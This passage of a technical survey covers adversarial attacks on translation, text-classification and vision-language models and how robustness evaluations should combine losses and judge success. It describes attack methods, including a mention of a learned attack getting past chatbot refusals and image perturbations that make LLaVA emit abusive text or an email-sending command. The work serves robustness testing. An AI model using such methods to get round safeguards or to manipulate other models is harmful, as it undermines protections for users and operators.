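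Suppose the model can write only two captions. "A brown horse" has probability 0.75 and damage 0, while "a black dog" has probability 0.25 and damage 0.8. Raising a certain pixel value changes their log-probabilities at rates of −1 and 3. The true gradient is 0.25 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.6. The table shows the estimates an attacker could get from two samples.

| Captions sampled | Chance (%) | Estimate from the damage | Estimate from the damage minus 0.2 |
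|---|---|---|---|
| Both "a brown horse" | 56 | 0 | 0.2 |
| One of each | 38 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Both "a black dog" | 6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Both kinds of estimate average 0.6, but the plain damage gives no direction in more than half of the draws. The last column subtracts a baseline of 0.2, the average damage, so a correct caption gets a negative weight and the step makes it less probable. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the estimate, because ∇ₓ log p averages to zero over the model's outputs, and here it lowers the standard deviation from 0.73 to 0.49. *Adversarial Neural Machine Translation* (2017) trains a translator with REINFORCE and uses a moving average of past rewards as the baseline.

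The estimate works badly when the model is confident. If a wrong output has a probability of 1 per cent, ten samples will all be correct about 90 per cent of the time. At the start of an attack the baseline is also near zero, so the attacker learns almost nothing from those samples. A likelihood or margin loss doesn't depend on the model making a mistake first, so an attacker could start with one of those and switch to the estimate once wrong outputs appear.

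Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Drawing ten samples at each of 500 steps means generating and scoring 5,000 texts, whereas a likelihood attack scores one fixed text per step without decoding. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the same average to train translators and approximated it with 12 candidates from beam search.

The estimate avoids two weaknesses of losses on a fixed answer. It scores each word after a prefix that the model itself wrote, so the prefix is never out of date, and a good scorer does not count replacing "horse" with "pony" as damage. However, if the model uses greedy decoding, J can increase without changing the output. For example, raising the probability of "a black dog" from 0.25 to 0.45 increases J, but the model still writes "a brown horse".

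### Learning which words to replace

The score-function estimate also works without access to the victim's gradients. The attacker trains a separate program to propose edits, tries the edits on the victim, and makes each one more or less probable according to the damage it caused. This requires gradients only through the attacker's own program.

In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained such a program to attack translation systems. It moves through the source sentence and decides at each token whether to replace it with another token that has a similar vector. Its reward at the end is the relative fall in BLEU. After each decision, a second network, the discriminator, checks whether the altered sentence still matches the reference translation. If the discriminator rejects every sentence in a batch, the round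 ends with a penalty.

Zou and colleagues compared this method with a search that uses gradients of a surrogate loss on the reference. The table gives BLEU scores, with the gradient search set to change 20 per cent of the tokens. At these settings, human raters gave both methods similar scores for preserving the sentences' meaning, between 3.69 and 3.95 out of 5.

| Translator | No attack | Gradient search | Learned edits |
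|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, transformer | 44.1 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Chinese–English, recurrent | 40.9 | 32.9 | 31.6 |
| English–German, transformer | 29.1 | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| English–German, recurrent | 25.4 | 19.4 | 21.3 |
| English–French, transformer | 34.7 | 23.0 | 21.3 |
| English–French, recurrent | 32.6 | 22.7 | 22.3 |

Neither method was consistently stronger, so using BLEU as the reward did not clearly cause more damage than using a surrogate. Training took about 30 hours on one graphics card, but the program could then attack new sentences faster than the gradient search, and without reference translations.

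The discriminator may also have produced fairer attacks. In one Chinese sentence, a more aggressive gradient search changed "16 candidates" to "6" and "president" to "foreign minister", so a correct translation had to change too. In another, the learned program replaced a suffix in the word for a perpetrator with one of similar meaning, and the resulting translation had "the victim" in custody.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, applied the idea to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their program is a version of BERT with only 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters left trainable. Its reward for changing x to x′ is the drop in the victim's confidence in the correct label:

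r = p(y | x) − p(y | x′)

This reward is itself a surrogate, because it rises when the victim becomes less confident, even if the predicted label stays correct. The attack needs the victim's probabilities but not its gradients. It removes tokens one at a time to find the three that matter most, then tries up to 40 replacements at each position until the predicted label changes. The table gives the victim's accuracy after each attack and the average number of queries per example, on SNLI and the two parts of MNLI.

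| Attack | SNLI accuracy (%) | Queries | MNLI matched accuracy (%) | Queries | MNLI mismatched accuracy (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.0 | 13 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Same program, untrained | 5.7 | 18 | 3.0 | 14 | 2.1 | 32 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 5.7 | 16 | 7.9 | 19 | 7.0 | 24 |
| TextFooler | 4.0 | 60 | 9.6 | 78 | 8.3 | 86 |

Attacks that see only the chosen label, not the probabilities, lowered SNLI accuracy further, to 1.3 per cent, but used 1,000 queries per example. The query counts for RL-ATTACK exclude queries made during training. Training improved the attack on all three datasets, but the untrained program already removed nearly all of the accuracy, so most of the effect comes from the search.

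Some of these errors may be correct answers, because an edit can change what the correct answer is. Chen and colleagues defined a second reward for preserving meaning, but gave it zero weight in their final configuration. One of their edits changes the full stop after "people" to a "g", which should not affect the answer, but replacing three words in a short sentence can easily change whether it follows from another. The victim models also choose among only three labels, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on long answers. Chen and colleagues also tested the method on getting past chatbots' refusals, where it did better than an established attack in four of six settings.

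### Changing the class of a translation

An attacker may want more specific damage than a low BLEU score. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, tried to change the class of translations, for instance by turning a negative film review into a positive one. Their attack, ACT, replaces words in the source sentence and uses only the translator's output and the logits of a classifier applied to that output.

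An attack like this can fool the classifier while the translation stays correct. In one example, an older attack changed "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" to "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting". The French translation was accurate, but the classifier labelled it positive. ACT instead produced "unflinchingly bleak and upsetting", which the translator mistranslated into French that means "light and moving, endless".

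To favour mistakes by the translator, ACT stops only when two conditions hold:

- The BLEU similarity between the old and new translations is below 0.4.
- The classifier's highest logit for another class exceeds the logit of the correct class by more than 2.

The search also uses both models to decide which words to replace. It gives each altered sentence the score w + 3s, where w is the classifier's logit for the correct class and s is the similarity between the translations. It first replaces the words whose removal lowers this score most. Sadrizadeh and colleagues then counted successes with a second classifier that the attack had not used.

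ACT builds on two existing word-replacement methods, TextFooler and BAE. It was compared with three untargeted attacks: kNN, which swaps words for neighbours in the translator's vector space; TransFool, which uses a language model's vectors to preserve meaning; and an untargeted version of Seq2Sick. The table covers English–French translations of film reviews from SST-2 and news items from AG's News.

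| Attack | Reviews: class changed (%) | Reviews: BLEU against old translation | News: class changed (%) | News: BLEU against old translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 9.0 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 40.8 |
| Seq2Sick | 2.1 | 41.8 | – | – |
| TransFool | 10.2 | 44.9 | 3.3 | 48.6 |
| ACT with TextFooler | 40.2 | 29.7 | 22.8 | 25.6 |
| ACT with BAE | 38.1 | 45.7 | 7.6 | 36.1 |

ACT changed the class of reviews about four times as often as the best of the other attacks, although kNN had access to the translator's gradients. The comparison favours ACT, since the other attacks were not designed to change the class. But it shows that BLEU can drop a lot without changing whether a review sounds positive or negative.

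Using both stopping conditions also improved the attack. When the TextFooler version stopped as soon as the label changed, it succeeded on 28.1 per cent of reviews according to the second classifier, and the translations had a BLEU similarity of 58.2. With both conditions, the success rate rose to 40.2 per cent and the similarity fell to 29.7. The altered source sentences were slightly less similar to the originals and less natural.

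Sadrizadeh and colleagues had fluent French speakers label 80 of the translations from successful attacks as positive or negative. They report 71.3 per cent agreement with the dataset's labels and conclude that the attack mainly fooled the translator. But agreement with those labels would mean that most translations had kept their original sentiment, so their conclusion makes sense only if the agreement was with the classifier. In that case, applying the same share to all successes would lower ACT's success rate on reviews from about 40 to 29 per cent.

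The annotators saw only the French, so they could not judge whether an edit had also changed the meaning of the English. One attack replaced "entertaining" with "goofy" in a film review, and the translation became "nasty". "Nasty" is a bad translation of "goofy", but the edit had already made the English review less clearly positive.

### When the attack exploits the scorer

A scorer that works well on ordinary text may fail on text optimised to score well. Yan and colleagues found extreme cases by training translation models to maximise automatic quality measures. When they trained an English-to-German model to maximise BLEURT, a neural measure, its BLEURT score rose by 15 per cent while its BLEU score fell to zero. For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced one of two nearly identical garbled hotel reviews. BLEURT scored one of these reviews at 0.87 even when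 the reference was just "123".

An attacker who searches for translations with the lowest scores faces the same problem, because the search may find good translations that the scorer wrongly rejects. Testing the result with another measure helps, but the second measure may make similar mistakes. Yan and colleagues found that measures built on the same pretrained model tended to rise and fall together. Not every neural measure failed in their tests, and adding word-level constraints, such as the usual likelihood loss, made training more robust.

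A scorer can also reward changes unrelated to the victim's weaknesses. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) used a network that predicts from a source text alone how well systems will translate it. The network is differentiable, so they could use its gradient to choose word replacements without running a translator. Without constraints, the search produced nonsense, which is hard to translate because it has no clear meaning. They therefore added a loss from a grammar classifier and, in one version, a second phase to make the text more fluent.

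That version lowered the average translation quality, measured by the neural metric xCOMET, from 0.93 to 0.82, while paraphrasing lowered it to 0.88. A human study also found worse translations. But the method is meant for building harder tests and does not preserve meaning. It turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) needs no gradient. It prompts a language model with the current translation and its score to write a text that is even harder to translate.

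Even a fairly accurate scorer can produce false successes if the attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct answers, and its errors are independent, an attacker who tries 20 harmless edits has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that false positives similarly inflate the success rates of attacks that count as successful if a judge flags any of several outputs. Correcting for them sharply lowered the success rates of several methods, and in one case the method that had seemed best became the worst. Collecting several flagged outputs, instead of stopping at the first, made the evaluation more reliable.

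### Where direct optimisation is worth the cost

An attacker who only wants a high error rate may gain little from the extra computation. In the Polish speech test by Nafez and colleagues, AutoAttack, which includes a component for the word error rate, did hardly more damage than PGD on the training loss alone. They computed both attacks on the public model and transferred them to a defended one, so a direct search on the defended model might have gained more.

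Direct optimisation is more useful when ordinary surrogates do not track the damage the attacker wants, such as a change in the sentiment of a review. ACT needs many queries to do this. With TextFooler, it took about 27 seconds per sentence on two A100 graphics cards, compared with 17 seconds without the added conditions. An attacker could first use a fast surrogate to find inputs that produce wrong translations, then use the slower search to find inputs whose translations reverse the meaning.

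## How should a robustness test combine losses and judge success?

Attacks that use different losses often break different inputs, so a robustness test should run several on each input and keep the worst result. The test also needs a measure of success that doesn't count a reworded correct answer as an error. Researchers have found many more failures by attacking several correct answers in turn, but they have mostly used the likelihood loss.

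### Keeping the worst result for each input

A failed attack doesn't prove that an input is safe, so the share of inputs on which every attack fails is only an upper bound on robustness. Further attacks can lower this bound but can't raise it.

Suppose an attack using loss A breaks 70 of 100 inputs and an attack using loss B breaks 65. An evaluator who ran only attack A would report 30 per cent robustness. If 50 inputs fail under both attacks, 20 only under A and 15 only under B, then 85 fail under at least one, so the model's robustness is at most 15 per cent.

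For captions and other outputs with a graded score, the same rule is

R = (1/N) Σᵢ minₖ sᵢₖ

where sᵢₖ is the score of the output for input i after attack k. The evaluator takes the minimum for each input before averaging. If two captions score 0 and 80 after attack A, and 60 and 10 after attack B, the attacks' averages are 40 and 35. The average of the worst scores is only 5.

The value of a second loss depends on how many inputs it breaks that the first did not. A loss C that breaks only 20 inputs, all of which survived A, would bring the total to 90 and add more than B does.

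Picking the worst output for each input suits some measures better than others. A dataset's CIDEr score is an average over images, so the evaluator can pick the worst caption for each image. Word error rate also works, because the number of reference words is fixed and the evaluator can pick the transcript with the most errors. BLEU usually pools the word matches from all sentences before computing one score, so picking the worst translation of each sentence may not give the lowest score. An evaluator can use a sentence-level score instead.

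A test should also carry the worst answer found for each question over to larger budgets. If Fox and colleagues had done this with the same questions at every budget, Llama's accuracy could not have been higher at 128/255 than at 4/255.

Because false successes accumulate over many attempts, the evaluator should check the selected failures with a second judge or by hand.

### The Robust CLIP procedure

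Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced the FARE encoder and a test that applies this principle. For captions, the test works as follows:

1. Attack the image for 100 iterations of APGD at half precision, raising the NLL of one of its five human captions.
2. Generate a caption for the altered image and compute its CIDEr score against all five human captions.
3. Drop the image from further attacks if the score is below 10 on COCO or 2 on Flickr30k. Both thresholds are less than a tenth of LLaVA's normal score.
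4. Repeat with the other human captions on the images that remain.
5. For the images still left, start from the altered version with the lowest score and attack the same human caption again at single precision.

Half precision uses 16 bits per number and single precision uses 32. Single precision makes the attack stronger but slower, so the test uses it only on the images that are hardest to break. If each half-precision attack broke half of the remaining images, 500 images would need about 970 half-precision runs instead of 2,500, and only about 16 images would reach the last step.

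As a side effect, an image with a score of 9 gets no further attacks, even if they could lower its score to 0. The reported average may therefore be slightly too high, but this matters little when the clean average is around 100.

Schlarmann and colleagues compared the procedure with the earlier single attack by Schlarmann and Hein. They ran both on OpenFlamingo, using 200 examples each from COCO and the VQAv2 question set. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO and accuracy for VQAv2.

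| Encoder and budget | COCO, single attack | COCO, full procedure | VQAv2, single attack (%) | VQAv2, full procedure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 2/255 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| CLIP, 4/255 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.9 | 30.4 | 38.0 | 26.3 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 29.8 | 21.4 |

With ordinary CLIP, either attack is enough to show that the model is broken, but with FARE the conclusion depends on which attack is used. OpenFlamingo with FARE scores 74.1 on clean COCO images. At 2/255, it keeps about nine tenths of that score under the single attack and about four tenths under the full procedure. The full procedure was also faster, taking 40 minutes on average instead of more than five hours.

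The comparison doesn't show which change helped most, because the full procedure attacks several captions, gives each image more attempts and mixes two levels of precision. Running the single attack from five random starting points would have separated the benefit of more captions from that of more attempts.

Every stage of the captioning test uses the likelihood loss. In the same paper, Schlarmann and colleagues tested CLIP as an image classifier with both cross-entropy and a targeted version of the DLR margin loss. They could likewise have added a margin or encoder attack to the captioning test, run only on the images where the earlier stages failed. The earlier stages succeed on most images when the model is undefended, so most of the extra computation would go to testing defended models, where the added attack is needed.

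Reusing images built for an undefended model is not a substitute for attacking the defended model directly. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, reused images left the COCO score of LLaVA with FARE about normal, while a direct attack lowered it to 40.9.

### Why aim for "Maybe"?

For question answering, Schlarmann and colleagues attack the five most common of the ten human answers and stop attacking a question once its score reaches zero. They then add targeted attacks at single precision, first towards the answer "Maybe" and then towards "Word". On TextVQA, the "Maybe" attack was enough.

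The test uses "maybe" and "Word" as targets because both are wrong answers to almost every question in these datasets. Any other wrong answer the model writes during the attack also counts as a success. If a human annotator answered "maybe", the usual scoring gives the model credit for it.

A target helps most when a question has several correct wordings. The table shows how one step of each attack would change the logits of four possible answers to a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is yes.

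| Answer | Probability | Push when lowering "yes" | Push when raising "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| yeah | 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| no | 0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Maybe | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.98 |

The attack on "yes" pushes up "yeah" the most, but "yeah" is also correct. The attack towards "Maybe" pushes down every other answer, so the evaluator doesn't need a list of correct answers.

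However, a particular wrong answer is harder to reach than just any wrong answer, and some targets are much harder than others. Schlarmann and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 500 iterations on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP at 2/255. The model output "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore" for all 25 images, but it output a command to send an email for only 7. A single common word should be an easier target than either. It still makes sense to try untargeted attacks first, then use targeted attacks on the questions the model still answers correctly.

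### Lowering several correct answers at once

If the evaluator can list the correct wordings, the loss can lower all of them together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, use such a loss on the first token of the answer. Let C be a set of correct variants, such as "yes" and "Yeah", and W a set of wrong answers, which they call anchors. The attacker minimises

L = (1/|C|) Σ log p_g − (1/|W|) Σ log p_a, with g running over C and a over W

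The first term makes the correct variants less likely. Zhang and colleagues add the second because no list can include every correct wording. Without the second term, the attack might suppress "yes" and "Yeah" but leave the model to answer "yep".

The formula is simpler than it looks. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus the log of the softmax's denominator, which is the same for all tokens. Since both terms are averages, the denominator cancels:

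L = average logit in C − average logit in W

The loss is therefore a score margin between two groups of words. Unlike the gradient of the likelihood loss, its gradient with respect to the logits doesn't shrink when the model assigns its answer a very high probability.

Averaging creates a different problem, because a word the model was never going to write can make the loss fall a long way. The next table gives made-up logits for two correct and two wrong answers.

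| | yes | Yeah | no | never | Loss | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | yes |
| Attack A | 5 | −4 | 3 | 0 | −1.0 | yes |
| Attack B | 3.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | no |

An attacker who minimises L would prefer A, although only B changes the answer. Subtracting the highest logit in W from the highest in C would avoid this, because that margin is 2 for the clean input, 2 for A and −1 for B.

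Neither version directly raises or lowers the score of a word outside both sets, so "yep" could still be the most likely first token. If the evaluator put every unlisted token into W, "yep" would count as wrong and the attack might make it more likely. A short list of answers that are certainly wrong is safer. The first token is also a poor guide to some longer answers, since "No" can begin "No doubt about it".

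### Low scores for correct answers, and the reverse

A low CIDEr or BLEU score is only indirect evidence of an error. If the human captions say a man is riding a bike down a street, the caption "a cyclist pedals past some shops" will score close to zero even if it is accurate. An attack that makes the model choose unusual words can therefore look as harmful as one that makes it describe the wrong scene. Paraphrase is an unlikely explanation when scores fall almost to zero across a whole dataset, but it matters more when two attacks differ by a few points.

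Lenient scoring causes the opposite mistake. Under the usual rule for visual questions, an answer gets full credit if at least three of the ten annotators gave it. Fox and colleagues gave full credit if the model's answer matched any one annotator's answer, or if either contained the other. This rule accepts "snow", "unknown" and "I do not know" when the human answer is "no", and "2012" when it is "1".

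This may be another reason why their attack appeared so weak. At 2/255, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA lost only seven points on VQAv2 in their test. Schlarmann and colleagues measured a fall from 74.5 to 2.9 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version at the same budget. The two tests used different models, questions and attacks as well as different scoring, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Rescoring the saved answers under the usual rule would have isolated the effect of scoring without any new attacks.

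### Edits that change the correct answer

An edit to a source sentence can also change its correct translation. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) accounts for this by subtracting the change in the source's meaning from the damage to the output.

Let s be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1. Let d be the relative fall in the translation's score against the reference, or zero if the score rises. The attack succeeds if

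d − (1 − s) > 0

Suppose an edit lowers a translation's score from 0.6 to 0.3, so the relative drop, d, is 0.5. If the source similarity is 0.9, the result is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the attack succeeds. If the similarity is 0.4, the result is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the attack fails because the edit changed the source more than it damaged the translation.

Under this rule, an attack that misspells every word, like the one by Ebrahimi and colleagues, has to do much more damage than one that changes a single letter. This encourages attackers to make fewer, more careful edits and keeps evaluators from faulting the translator for mistranslating nonsense.

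The result is only as reliable as the similarity measure. Michel and colleagues recommend chrF, which compares short sequences of characters and matched human ratings better than BLEU did. A misspelling lowers chrF only slightly, as it should. But changing "the patient is not allergic" to "the patient is now allergic" also lowers it only slightly, so an accurate translation of the second sentence could count as a successful attack. A person, or a model that checks whether two sentences mean the same thing, would catch the change in meaning.

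The subtraction also gives equal weight to a loss of 0.1 in source similarity and a relative loss of 0.1 in translation quality. These losses may not be comparable, especially if the evaluator uses different measures for the two languages. Reporting s and d separately would let readers apply their own threshold.

### Using a language model as the judge

A language model can recognise a paraphrase that CIDEr would reject. Xie, Bie and colleagues, in *Chain of Attack*, wanted one method of computing success rates for both targeted and untargeted attacks on image captions. They give the judge three texts: a description of the original image, the attacker's target and the victim's output. The judge reasons step by step and then assigns a score:

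- 0 if the output is similar to the original text.
- 0.5 if it is unrelated to both texts.
- 1 if it roughly matches the target and names the same main objects.

In one example, the original text describes a rooster in a grassy field and the target is a horse-drawn trolley full of people. The model wrote "A small bus traveling down a street", and the judge gave it 0.5. In another, the target was a few guys playing beach volleyball, the model described a group of men playing volleyball on the beach, and the judge gave it 1.

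An untargeted attack has succeeded in both cases, because the output no longer describes the original image. The evaluator should therefore count the outputs that score at least 0.5 rather than average the scores. An average of 0.5 over 100 images could mean that the attack fooled the model every time without reaching the target, which is an untargeted success rate of 100 per cent, or that it reached the target 50 times and failed 50 times, which is a rate of 50 per cent.

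The scale works well for complete changes of subject but less well for partial errors. One of Xie and colleagues' examples starts with a young boy holding a large fish in front of the water, and the model's output is "A man is holding a large fish in his hands." The instructions imply a score of 0 because the texts are similar, but the output may be wrong about who is in the picture, and an untargeted test should perhaps count that error.

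The judge is also instructed to assess similarity rather than truth. If the original text mentions a bird on a birch tree and the new caption describes the forest behind it, the judge could call the texts unrelated although both are accurate. Showing the judge the image, as He and colleagues later did, helps with such cases, but their judge's decisions still often differed from those of their human annotators. An evaluator should have people label a sample of outputs from every attack, because the judge may be stricter with the kind of text that one loss tends to produce.

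### What recent evaluations run

The June 2026 tests by Malik and colleagues, among the most thorough on vision-language models, used 500 images from each of six datasets. Their single attack runs 100 iterations of APGD on one reference answer, and their ensemble follows the Robust CLIP approach. The table gives accuracy averaged over four question-answering datasets at 8/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Single attack (%) | Ensemble (%) |
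|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL-H | 25.8 | 21.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 34.0 | 30.2 |

AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-L are encoders that other researchers trained on attacked images using huge sets of image–text pairs. AdvXL-H had further training on ImageNet.

FARE and AdvXL-H appear equally robust under the single attack, but AdvXL-H is seven points ahead under the ensemble. The apparent gain from training LLaVA itself on attacked images also rises, from 1.5 points under the single attack to 4.3 under the ensemble. A weak test can therefore rank defences in the wrong order, as well as overstate how robust they all are.

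Malik and colleagues also retested a simple published defence that adds text to the prompt. Some versions warn the model that the image may have been altered, while others add random characters or sentences. The original study had tested the defence against a single attack. Against the ensemble, the added text helped an undefended LLaVA only marginally.

Defences that use randomness need a further change to the attack. Malik and colleagues tried adding random noise to the image before the model processes it. An attack computed without that noise might fail simply because the noise disturbs it. They therefore averaged the loss over several noisy copies at each step:

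maximise (1/K) Σₖ L(x + δ + nₖ)

where n₁ to n_K are random noise patterns. Even against this attack, the noise brought the undefended model's scores up to levels comparable with robust models. Malik and colleagues caution that the protection doesn't extend to an attacker with full access who adapts completely to the defence.

These results provide much less evidence about the choice of loss, because the main table compares one reference answer with several, and both attacks use likelihood. Malik and colleagues also tested their own most robust model with a Carlini and Wagner attack and a variant that favours smooth changes to the image. The model performed similarly under all three attacks, and they concluded that its robustness is not specific to one of them.

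That conclusion needs more detailed results. Their chart averages the clean and attacked scores, which halves any difference between attacks. If the clean score is 92 and two attacks lower it to 65 and 45, the averages are 78.5 and 68.5. Similar averages also don't prove that the attacks succeeded on the same images. If two attacks each leave 60 per cent of answers correct, the share that stays correct under both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

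Other recent evaluations leave the same question open. Fox and colleagues used only one loss. Mei and colleagues reported encoder and likelihood attacks on separate lines, so readers can compare the averages, but the averages don't show how many images only one of the attacks could break.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison of two losses should use the same model, inputs and perturbation budget. Several other conditions are easier to overlook.

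| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | At 2/255, targeted attacks on LLaVA succeeded 59.3 per cent of the time after 500 iterations and every time after 10,000, as Schlarmann and colleagues found. |
| Restarts and other attempts | Attacking five reference answers gives an attack five chances. A loss with only one answer should get five random starts. |
| Optimiser and step size | He and colleagues' switch from sign steps to Adam increased the damage by nearly as much as their attack's whole lead over PGD. |
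| Precision | Half precision can round a small gradient to zero, which may hurt one loss more than another. |
| Decoding | A different prompt, temperature or length limit can change the output without any change in the attack. |
| Judge | A lenient rule can hide errors, and a strict one can count paraphrases as errors. |

The number of steps also has to suit the step size. With a budget of 2/255, Fox and colleagues took five steps of about 0.5/255. A pixel value needs four of those steps to move from its original value to the edge of the budget, so the attack had little chance to correct a step in the wrong direction. Fox and colleagues themselves list too few iterations, poor step sizes and an unsuitable loss among the common reasons why a defence looks stronger than it is.

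Losses run for the same number of steps don't always use the same amount of computation. An encoder loss needs far less per step than a likelihood loss, and a loss that requires new samples needs more. An evaluator can report the comparison twice, once with equal steps and once with equal computing time.

To test whether a second loss is worth adding, the evaluator can compare loss A with ten random starts against losses A and B with five each. Suppose A breaks 70 of 100 inputs with five starts and 78 with ten, while the combination breaks 85. Adding five starts with B breaks 15 more inputs, but five more starts with A would have broken eight more, so changing the loss gains only seven. Publishing the outcome for every input under each loss would let other researchers check which inputs both losses break and add their own attacks to the total.
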